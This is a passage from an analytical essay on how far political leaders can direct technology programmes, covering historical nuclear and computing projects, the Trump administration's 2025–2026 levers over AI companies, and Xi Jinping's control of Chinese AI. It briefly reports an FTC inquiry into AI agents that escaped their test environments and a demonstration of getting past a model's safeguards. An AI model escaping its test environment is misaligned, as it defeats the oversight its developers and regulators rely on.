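Germany had a nuclear programme before the United States did. Early in 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would not arrive in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. In June, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues. According to Speer's memoirs, they asked for so little money that he offered them more, and they said they couldn't use it yet. Speer mentioned the subject to Hitler only briefly. Germany continued small reactor experiments while it spent heavily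 on the V-2 rocket.

Soldiers and scientists had therefore settled the question of a bomb programme before it reached Hitler. A different chancellor with the same advisers might well have ended up without a bomb too, but might not have driven Jewish scientists out of German universities from 1933. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, made the calculation in 1940 that convinced the British government a bomb was practical. Hans Bethe, another refugee, led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Hitler probably influenced the nuclear race more by driving out Jewish scientists than by any decision about bombs.

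In the late 1960s, the Soviet leadership wanted one family of compatible computers for the whole Eastern bloc. Ministers and senior scientists chose to copy the IBM System/360, against the advice of engineers who wanted to develop Soviet designs or work with the British company ICL. IBM had spent about $5 billion on the System/360, and copying it seemed likely to avoid much of that cost and give Soviet users a huge library of existing software.

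The engineers succeeded in making the copies, but IBM had announced the original in 1964 and was already selling its successor when the Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s. Historians still argue about how much the decision to copy IBM caused the later Soviet lag, since weak chip manufacturing would have held back domestic designs too. Leonid Brezhnev's personal role seems to have been slight, and another general secretary would probably have accepted the same recommendation.

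Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest precedent for a state AI programme. In 1982, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, using logic programming and specialised parallel hardware. It spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. The researchers built working parallel machines, but ordinary commercial computers improved so fast that hardly anyone wanted specialised ones. Logic programming also turned out not to be the main route to capable AI. Officials ran the project throughout, under six prime ministers, so it is better evidence about state direction than about leaders.

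China's 863 Programme began with a leader's decision but gave experts much more freedom to change course. In March 1986, four senior scientists warned Deng Xiaoping in a letter that China would fall behind in advanced technology, and he endorsed the letter within days. The government planned to spend about 10 billion yuan over fifteen years on seven fields, including biotechnology, space and information technology. The computing experts first drew on Japan's Fifth Generation project, then switched to more conventional parallel machines, and that work helped to found China's supercomputer industry. The space research contributed to China's crewed flights.

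Other Chinese leaders in 1986 also wanted to modernise science, so without Deng the country would probably still have started a similar programme, though perhaps a later or smaller one. His approval mattered because it got the proposal past the ministries quickly. The programme lasted until 2016, almost two decades after his death.

### Leaders who want the bomb and leaders who get it

Nuclear weapons offer enough cases to look for patterns. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. They argued that former rebels value national independence more, trust allies less and take more risks. In their draft, former rebels were 542 per cent more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons, after allowing for differences such as civil war and type of government. The effect remained when they compared leaders within the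 same country.

*Rebel With A Bomb* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2015), a summary of the published study, reports that former rebels are five times as likely as other leaders to seek nuclear weapons. It applies the study's model to Ukraine in 1994, when the country agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. The president, Leonid Kuchma, had never been a rebel, and the model gave Ukraine a 9 per cent chance of seeking a bomb. With a former rebel in office and everything else the same, the chance rose to 38 per cent. The counterfactual test calls for this sort of comparison, but the result relies on a correlation, and countries that let rebels reach power may differ from others in ways that no statistical control captures.

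Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that dictators who concentrate power in their own hands are especially drawn to nuclear weapons and face fewer constraints in pursuing them. But in CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer notes that such dictators are less likely to succeed. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* explains that these rulers weaken state institutions to protect themselves, and then lack the ones they need to manage a complex technical project.

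Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, makes the most detailed case for this. All seven countries that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those three took about 17 years on average, even though the relevant knowledge had become much easier to get. If success were unrelated to starting date, the chance of all seven early projects being among the ten successes would be about 0.6 per cent.

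Hymans argues that nuclear scientists work well when leaders respect their professional judgement, and badly when leaders rely on fear and greed. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the nuclear programme in the 1980s and made rival teams repeat each other's work. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

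Dictatorship alone doesn't explain this failure, because Stalin's programme was among the fastest. Hymans quotes the historian David Holloway's finding that Soviet physicists kept their autonomy inside the system Stalin built to manage them. China also succeeded, taking nine years despite famine. In a review of Hymans's book, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) credits Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese programme with real freedom while Mao gave it high priority. Hymans adds that the programme did badly whenever Mao interfered with the party, and well when the party kept him away. France built a bomb efficiently, though its leaders gave the project only lukewarm support.

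The slowdown may have other explanations. The most scientifically advanced countries went first, which left weaker states to try later. Export controls also became stricter, although Hymans says they had little force until the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. The average of 17 years comes from just three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years according to the timelines in Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, and he warns that the data on secret programmes are unreliable. The Iraqi evidence is stronger than the averages because it shows how interference slowed the work.

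Unlike Kamel, Kennedy asked advisers what was achievable before he set his deadline, gave NASA more than eight years, and left engineers to decide how to reach the Moon. They dropped their early plans and chose a separate lander that would meet the main spacecraft in lunar orbit. A president who demanded superintelligence by a particular election, or told laboratories which training method to use, would be acting more like Kamel.

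### Conditions for success

The programmes that most clearly succeeded had a goal that anyone could check, relied on science that experts mostly understood, and made something only the state wanted to buy. The table compares the seven programmes on these points.

| Programme | Clear goal | Known science | State the only buyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Bomb about three years after full approval |
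| Soviet bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bomb in four years |
| German bomb | Yes | Partly | Yes | No crash programme |
| Apollo | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Landing in eight years |
| Soviet IBM copies | Yes, but soon out of date | Yes | At home, yes | Working machines, years behind |
| Fifth Generation | No | No | No | Research machines with little market |
| 863 Programme | Several, which experts revised | Mixed | In some fields | Lasting research capacity |

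The conditions don't guarantee success. Germany had a clear goal and no commercial rivals, but its experts did not think they could finish in time. Soviet computing met all three conditions at home and still fell behind because companies abroad kept improving their products. Seven famous cases are also too few to establish a general rule.

AI only partly meets the condition of a clear goal. A government could order a training run of a given size, such as the one Berg and Ho estimated, and engineers could check whether they had completed it. However, the size of the run is only a means to an end. Everyone could see whether Apollo had landed, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence, and still less for whether people can control it. The people running a superintelligence project might therefore declare success too early, or fail to notice that a system had passed a dangerous level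 of capability.

AI falls somewhere between Apollo and the Fifth Generation in how much of the science is known. Developers have found that more compute and data reliably produce more capable models, so a government could buy progress with some confidence. They are much less able to predict which abilities will appear or how a model will behave. If a president had announced an AI Moonshot in 2005, the leading experts would probably not have chosen the large neural networks that now dominate the field. Planners starting today would have a better idea of what to build, but they could still commit to a method that companies soon abandon.

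AI differs most from the bomb and the Moon landing in who wants to buy it. Fuhrmann and Horowitz knew of no country that had sustained an effort to build nuclear weapons without a national leader's backing. Private companies have built frontier AI without a leader's order because they expect to sell it. Kennedy could create a Moon programme by deciding to have one, but a president who decides to pursue advanced AI joins an effort already under way. Judging by the successes of Roosevelt and Kennedy would therefore overstate what a leader could add to AI development. Those successes also provide little evidence about whether a leader could restrain it, since neither man had to stop companies from making something profitable.

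Some AI work looks more like the past programmes that succeeded. The state may be the only serious customer for the security work that Harris and Harris want it to fund, or for equipment to verify an international agreement. Engineers already understand much of what a secure building needs, and inspectors can test one by trying to break in. Apollo is therefore a better precedent for a leader who wants to fund this kind of work than for one who wants to build superintelligence.

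## What a US president can make AI companies do

Congress has never given the president general authority over AI. A president who wants something from an AI company has to use laws that Congress passed for other purposes, such as export controls and military purchasing, or rely on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government. Donald Trump's administration tried several of these methods in 2025 and 2026. One took two leading models offline within hours, but none stopped a company from training a new model.

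### Early access to new models

The government was testing frontier models before Trump returned to office. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a Commerce Department office evaluate their models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, and the office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported more than 40 assessments. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that these were public agreements with a civilian agency.

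The administration wanted more after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic thought the model was too dangerous to release publicly and let only the government and a few dozen trusted companies test it.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and officials help to choose the partners. The order cites no particular statute, one clause rules out reading it as a licensing requirement, and companies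 can decline to take part without breaking the law.

An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Tillipman recounts that the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly because of phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other industry figures. Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days later. A few callers seem to have influenced the terms at least as much as the president did.

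The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new money and leaves officials to define a covered model, and that the review misses any major developer that refuses to join. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the plan would also exempt lower-cost open models. The administration finalised the detailed framework that month, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished.

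### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a model it had recently released to the public. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

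The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce privately tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has mostly used such letters to restrict chip exports to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited its legal authority to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its authority over exports that might reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

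Lawyers found several problems with this:

- Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have it.
- The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from everywhere.
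- The rules on foreigners inside the United States restrict the "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code.

The government could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on a huge number of its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

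The administration had also removed a better legal option. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it that May.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also disputes the reason for the order. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which it thought other public models could also find. Anthropic complied with the order, but it believes that the government should use a transparent process set out in law to block unsafe releases.

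An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

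The weak legal case therefore made little practical difference. The government kept the models off the market for almost three weeks and got promises about later ones. The restriction on employees also affected work inside the laboratory, although the government did not order Anthropic to stop training models. American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a president who kept such a restriction in place for a year could probably slow a laboratory down a lot.

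It is less clear how much the withdrawal reflected Trump's own priorities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. One cabinet secretary could thus do this without an interagency process.

### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

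OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to give the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the release at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

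This was a request from the White House, not an order, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the voluntary framework, the export controls and the limits on GPT-5.6 together amount to licensing. He warns that a president could secretly favour a political party or a company in which his family had invested, though he does not say that either has happened. By October, in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), he was still asking which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

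Just Security argued that the courts would immediately stop any mandatory permit system that had no statute behind it. This may well be right about a written rule, but when a company agrees to a government request, there is no order for a judge to strike down. An informal system also gives officials more discretion than a licensing law would, because it lacks the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that such a law would give companies.

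The Commerce Department's system for reviewing AI models has continued. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the known delays have lasted only weeks so far.

### Government contracts

The government can also stop buying a company's products. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that this would not include autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Almost immediately, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military systems.

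Anthropic challenged its designations as a supply chain risk in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's main argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Nearly any company that updates its own software has a similar ability, so the reasoning could apply widely. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In mid-November, the ruling still stood.

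Tillipman thinks procurement could turn the voluntary testing framework into a mandatory one without any new law. An agency might first give bidders extra credit for having had their models tested, and later make testing a condition of winning the contract. The main contractor would then demand the same from its suppliers, so a laboratory could face the government's terms without signing a government contract. The government's security programme for cloud services similarly began as guidance in a memo and became a practical requirement for selling to agencies.

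Trump's memorandum of 5 June directs defence and intelligence agencies, where the law allows, to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of acting against its AI policies.

Procurement gives a president a lot of influence over companies that want federal business, but less over those prepared to lose it. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for its restrictions, but the company kept them and went to court, and investors still backed its stock-market debut.

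### Chips

Presidents have much firmer legal authority over chips, because export-control laws plainly cover physical goods of this kind. Biden's administration barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have capped sales to many other countries.

Trump has changed his policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to comply with Biden's limits. That summer it allowed the sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent.

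The Commerce Department wrote the H200 decision into its rules in January 2026. It would consider licences case by case and limit sales to China to half the volume American customers bought. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government arranged to collect its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

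Nvidia had lobbied for permission to sell its chips to China, so nobody had to coerce it. But a president cannot make China buy them, and Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. Congress could also intervene. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress review and block such sales, much as it can with major arms sales.

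Trump was also generous to the Gulf states. In May 2025 he and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

Decisions about chip exports could affect who controls advanced AI more than reviews of finished models do. A review might delay a model's release by three weeks, but a country that acquires a large stock of chips can use them to train and run models for years.

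### Ownership and emergency powers

In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, using grants that previous legislation had set aside for the company. In 2026 there was talk of similar stakes in AI companies, but no state owns any of the three leading laboratories.

Intel had good reasons to sell the government a stake, because it was short of money and depended on the grants. Anthropic and Google can raise money elsewhere. OpenAI might be more willing to sell if it is as short of capital as Pejic argues. But a minority stake wouldn't necessarily give the president control over research. Intel's deal gave the government no seat on the board.

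A president who simply seized an AI laboratory would face a legal precedent against it. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president a more limited power over private industry. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', allocate scarce materials, and demand information about industrial capacity. Biden relied on the act in an October 2023 executive order that required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump rescinded the executive order on his first day back in office.

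Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that during the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make the company remove its safeguards. He pointed out that this contradicted the other threat, since officials were calling Claude both a security risk and essential to national security. The Pentagon went ahead with the designation instead. The act would probably allow a president to put government orders for chips, power equipment or an existing model ahead of other customers' orders. It is much less clear that the act allows the government to make a company build a different product.

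### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing so far to a state-directed programme. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

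Despite the comparison, this project differs from what Aschenbrenner and the US-China Commission had in mind. Trump can direct the national laboratories because the government owns them, but the companies joined as partners and still set their own research goals. The order also depends on money from Congress, which would have to approve any budget on the scale of Apollo's.

### The Super Intelligence Force

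On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. A few days later he set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, not to build machines that surpass people. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other groups as consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and providers of critical infrastructure.

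Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three others:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

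The members disagree about what the government should do. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, including the model reviews, while Michael, like Sacks, is wary of anything that might slow development or protect the biggest companies from competition. Stan reports that Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The commission has the legal power to demand information from both companies.

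The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, which are due around the beginning of February 2027. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026) covered its initial meeting in mid-October. The Force does not appear to have published any decisions since then. At the start of December, Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser, was still writing about what the Force had a chance to do, in *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (RealClearPolitics, 2026).

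Kupor told Curi that everyone in the administration agrees with the president that "we need to win", but we can't infer from that what the Force will recommend. He suggested that the group might divide AI regulation among the existing agencies. That would make the process more orderly without giving the president any new power over the companies.

### What limits a president

Courts have limited the president unevenly. The Supreme Court stopped Truman within two months, but Anthropic waited about half a year for its two main rulings, which went in opposite directions. The controls on Fable ended a week after the first lawsuit. A president can therefore do a good deal in a few weeks that might not survive a full trial. Courts have also yet to settle some basic questions, such as whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach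 to Regulating AI Model Weights*. If weights do count as speech, the government would find it much harder to require approval before a company publishes them.

Congress could limit or strengthen these powers. It controls federal spending, and it could replace private letters and requests with a law that has clear criteria and judicial review. Conner wants the government to have a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with safeguards on how that power is used. Until Congress passes such a law, presidents will have a lot of room to improvise but no reliable authority to make companies pause training or merge their laboratories.

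Trump's own officials may limit him more often than either. Sacks helped weaken the June order from outside the government, and some members of the Force want opposite things. The government is also short of experts. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

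Trump's term ends in January 2029, a little over two years from now. Biden's main AI order lasted less than fifteen months before Trump rescinded it, and the next president could rescind the June order too. But nobody can easily recall chips that a foreign company has already received, and Tillipman expects testing requirements to outlast the administration once they are part of government contracts. If transformative AI arrives before 2029, the end of the term will come too late to undo much.

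### What another president would have done

Kamala Harris, Biden's vice-president, lost the 2024 election to Trump. The Biden administration's record is therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to what she would have done as president.

| Area | Biden administration | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Voluntary agreements with two companies, plus compulsory reports on very large training runs | Voluntary agreements with five companies, plus a classified NSA test |
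| Release of models | No forced withdrawals | Two models withdrawn, one launch limited |
| Chips for China | Barred the most advanced | Allowed the H200 for a share of the revenue |
| Chips for other countries | Planned caps on many | Dropped the caps and approved large Gulf sales |
| AI for science | Proposed a Department of Energy programme | Launched the Genesis Mission |

The two administrations look most alike on testing and science. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in the June order resemble those in the Biden order that Trump rescinded. In 2024, Biden's Department of Energy also proposed FASST, a plan to use the national laboratories' data and supercomputers for AI. A Harris administration would probably have continued this work under different names.

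The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos is harder to judge, because no model had comparable hacking abilities while Biden was in office. Even Conner, who is very critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Harris would probably have started with more experts and a more settled testing process, and might have kept the Diffusion Rule's legal category for model weights. These differences could have made a sudden withdrawal less likely, or easier to defend in court. Either way, they would have affected only one company's products, for a few weeks.

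The government's treatment of Anthropic looks more like this administration's choice. Another president might well have ended a contract over the same disagreement and bought from OpenAI instead. But the Biden administration seems much less likely to have called an American laboratory a supply-chain risk for wanting limits on autonomous weapons. Other companies may have learned from the dispute to avoid such limits, which could affect safety even if Anthropic eventually wins.

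Trump's influence is clearest in decisions about chip exports. Biden's administration had refused to let China buy chips as powerful as the H200, and members of both parties in Congress opposed the sale. Trump was able to approve it on his own authority, without new funding or cooperation from the laboratories. The likely alternative president would probably not have approved it, though the effect depends on how many chips China buys.

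## What China's leader can direct

Unlike Trump, Xi Jinping doesn't have to search old statutes for a power that fits AI. He has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, and neither the courts nor the legislature can overrule him. So far he has not turned China's AI industry into a single state project, and private companies still build the country's best models.

### If Xi believed in scale

In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two chip industry specialists what Xi would do if he were "scaling-pilled", meaning convinced that enough compute will produce general AI. His guests were Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Jon Y, who makes the YouTube channel Asianometry. Between them they suggested that Xi would pool the country's AI chips, build a huge power supply for them, get engineers and trade secrets from abroad, and hide the site.

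China had plenty of chips in 2024 but had spread them thinly. Dylan Patel estimated that China was importing more than a million Nvidia chips a year, mostly the H20, and had about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. American laboratories were training models on clusters of about 100,000 chips, while the best Chinese models seemed to come from a company with 10,000 to 16,000. To concentrate China's chips, Xi would have to put one company in charge and send it all of them.

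A rough calculation shows how much this would have achieved. In theory, the Huawei chip performs about 400 trillion operations a second. Suppose all 600,000 ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of that speed, as Berg and Ho assumed for an American project:

600,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 8×10²⁶ operations

A million H20s, at 148 trillion operations a second each, would add about 5×10²⁶ operations. The total, 1.3×10²⁷, is close to the 10²⁷ that Dylan Patel thought China could reach by 2026, and about three times the largest training run as of July 2025. But if the record kept growing fourfold a year, another developer would pass that total within a year. The estimate is also generous, because engineers would struggle to make Huawei and Nvidia chips work together on one model.

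No such pooling is known to have happened. The company Moonshot probably used far less computing power to train Kimi K3, one of China's best models of 2026, than a national project could. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters to process each token, or fragment of text. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each of these active parameters. If Moonshot trained K3 on 50 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, the main run took about 3×10²⁵ operations, or a fortieth of what the pooled chips of 2024 could have done.

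Xi could also have told factories to make more AI chips. Dylan Patel put the capacity of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at 25,000 to 35,000 advanced wafers a month, with perhaps 50 to 80 good AI chips on each wafer. On those figures, 600,000 chips would take about two weeks' output at most. Much of that capacity was going into Huawei phones. However, an order to SMIC would not have been enough, because AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

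Electricity was and still is the easy step for China. Dylan Patel recalled an estimate of 10 gigawatts of Bitcoin mining around the Three Gorges Dam, and thought China could build a gigawatt data centre there in six months. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, reports a widespread view in the industry that power has replaced chips as the main limit on AI. That view fits Europe better than China. In April 2026, OpenAI paused a large project in England, where industrial power was expensive and a grid connection could take three to eight years. China is putting new data centres in regions with plenty of energy.

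Jon Y would have started by contacting every Chinese national abroad who had family at home and asking for technical recipes and the names of suppliers. China's chip industry has relied on foreign experience before. SMIC caught up quickly after it hired Liang Mong Song, a brilliant engineer who had worked at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and then at Samsung.

Better evidence that the state can organise this kind of effort came in December 2025, when Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the extreme-ultraviolet machine that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines. Former ASML engineers had worked on the prototype, some under false names. It had not yet produced a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028. The project is much closer to a Manhattan Project than anything China is known to have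 done with AI models. It also resembles the past programmes that succeeded, because engineers can check whether the machine works and ASML has already shown that one can be built.

Dylan Patel thought that China could hide a data centre from foreign observers by building it in place of an aluminium smelter and making the aluminium elsewhere. Electricity use may be easy to hide, but customers of Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek would probably notice if a million chips and several hundred well-known researchers disappeared from those companies. Nobody can rule out a secret project, but there is no public sign of one on this scale.

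Both guests also saw drawbacks. Jon Y worried that Xi would put a bureaucrat in charge who thought mostly about politics, and that a saboteur could slip malicious code into one giant cluster. Dylan Patel wondered whether the project would crush companies like DeepSeek, which had done well without much official attention. He also wondered whether researchers would find fewer ways to save compute if they could no longer try competing ideas.

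### How an order would reach the companies

Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, described the chain of command in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. The Politburo has about two dozen members, seven of whom form its Standing Committee. Those seven used to rank as equals and sometimes overruled the general secretary. Xi has moved most decisions into small groups in which almost everyone else is his junior. Officials brief him on the options and he chooses one. Once he states a preference, anyone who is slow to comply risks being purged.

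Ding Xuexiang, the sixth-ranked member of the Standing Committee, is the official most likely to run a large AI programme. He directs the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party set up in March 2023 to oversee its drive for technological self-reliance. Outsiders did not know who led it until 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*. Zheng, who wrote the article, took the appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more. Shih's account suggests that the delegation is limited, because Ding owes his position to Xi's trust. Ding trained in metal forging and spent decades in Shanghai's government. Shih considers him one of the better people in the leadership to put in charge of AI.

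Even Ding would need Xi's help to pool Huawei's chips. Dwarkesh Patel asked what it would take to send them all to DeepSeek and build the data centres to hold them. Shih replied that power and construction come under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, so Ding would have to share control with other senior leaders. Xi could overcome this by decree or by creating a new body. Shih did not expect a new body, because the party cares most about the security side of AI and already has a cybersecurity group for that.

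The state also has money, though less than its announcements suggest. The Wire China reported that in March 2025 the NDRC announced a guidance fund of 1 trillion yuan, or $138 billion. The fund is meant to run for about 20 years, attract much of its capital from local governments and private investors, and cover several technologies besides AI. If spending were spread evenly, it would be about $7 billion a year, a small fraction of what the largest American cloud companies spend on infrastructure.

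State banks can lend far more. Shih explains that they will finance a company in a strategic industry that can produce what the government wants, even if it may never make a profit. The banks ask a panel at the industry ministry whether the company's technology is real. In theory the panel is neutral, but Shih says there have been many cases of corruption.

Officials have more direct ways to influence AI companies too:

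- **Chips.** In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for China.
- **Travel.** The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.
- **Foreign deals.** In January 2026 the commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore.

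Shih is also "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek can shut its systems down on the party's behalf, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this. This is an inference from how the party treats other companies, but a plausible one. Such a team would give the party control over DeepSeek's own service but not over copies of its models on servers abroad, which others can run because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

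### What Xi wants from AI

Xi rarely talks about AI as a race to build one decisive machine. In April 2025 he chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for national mobilisation and self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. He also wanted research to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and companies to lead innovation. A leader who believed that scaling up computing power was the main route to advanced AI would probably have agreed about the chips, but would have had less reason to emphasise applications.

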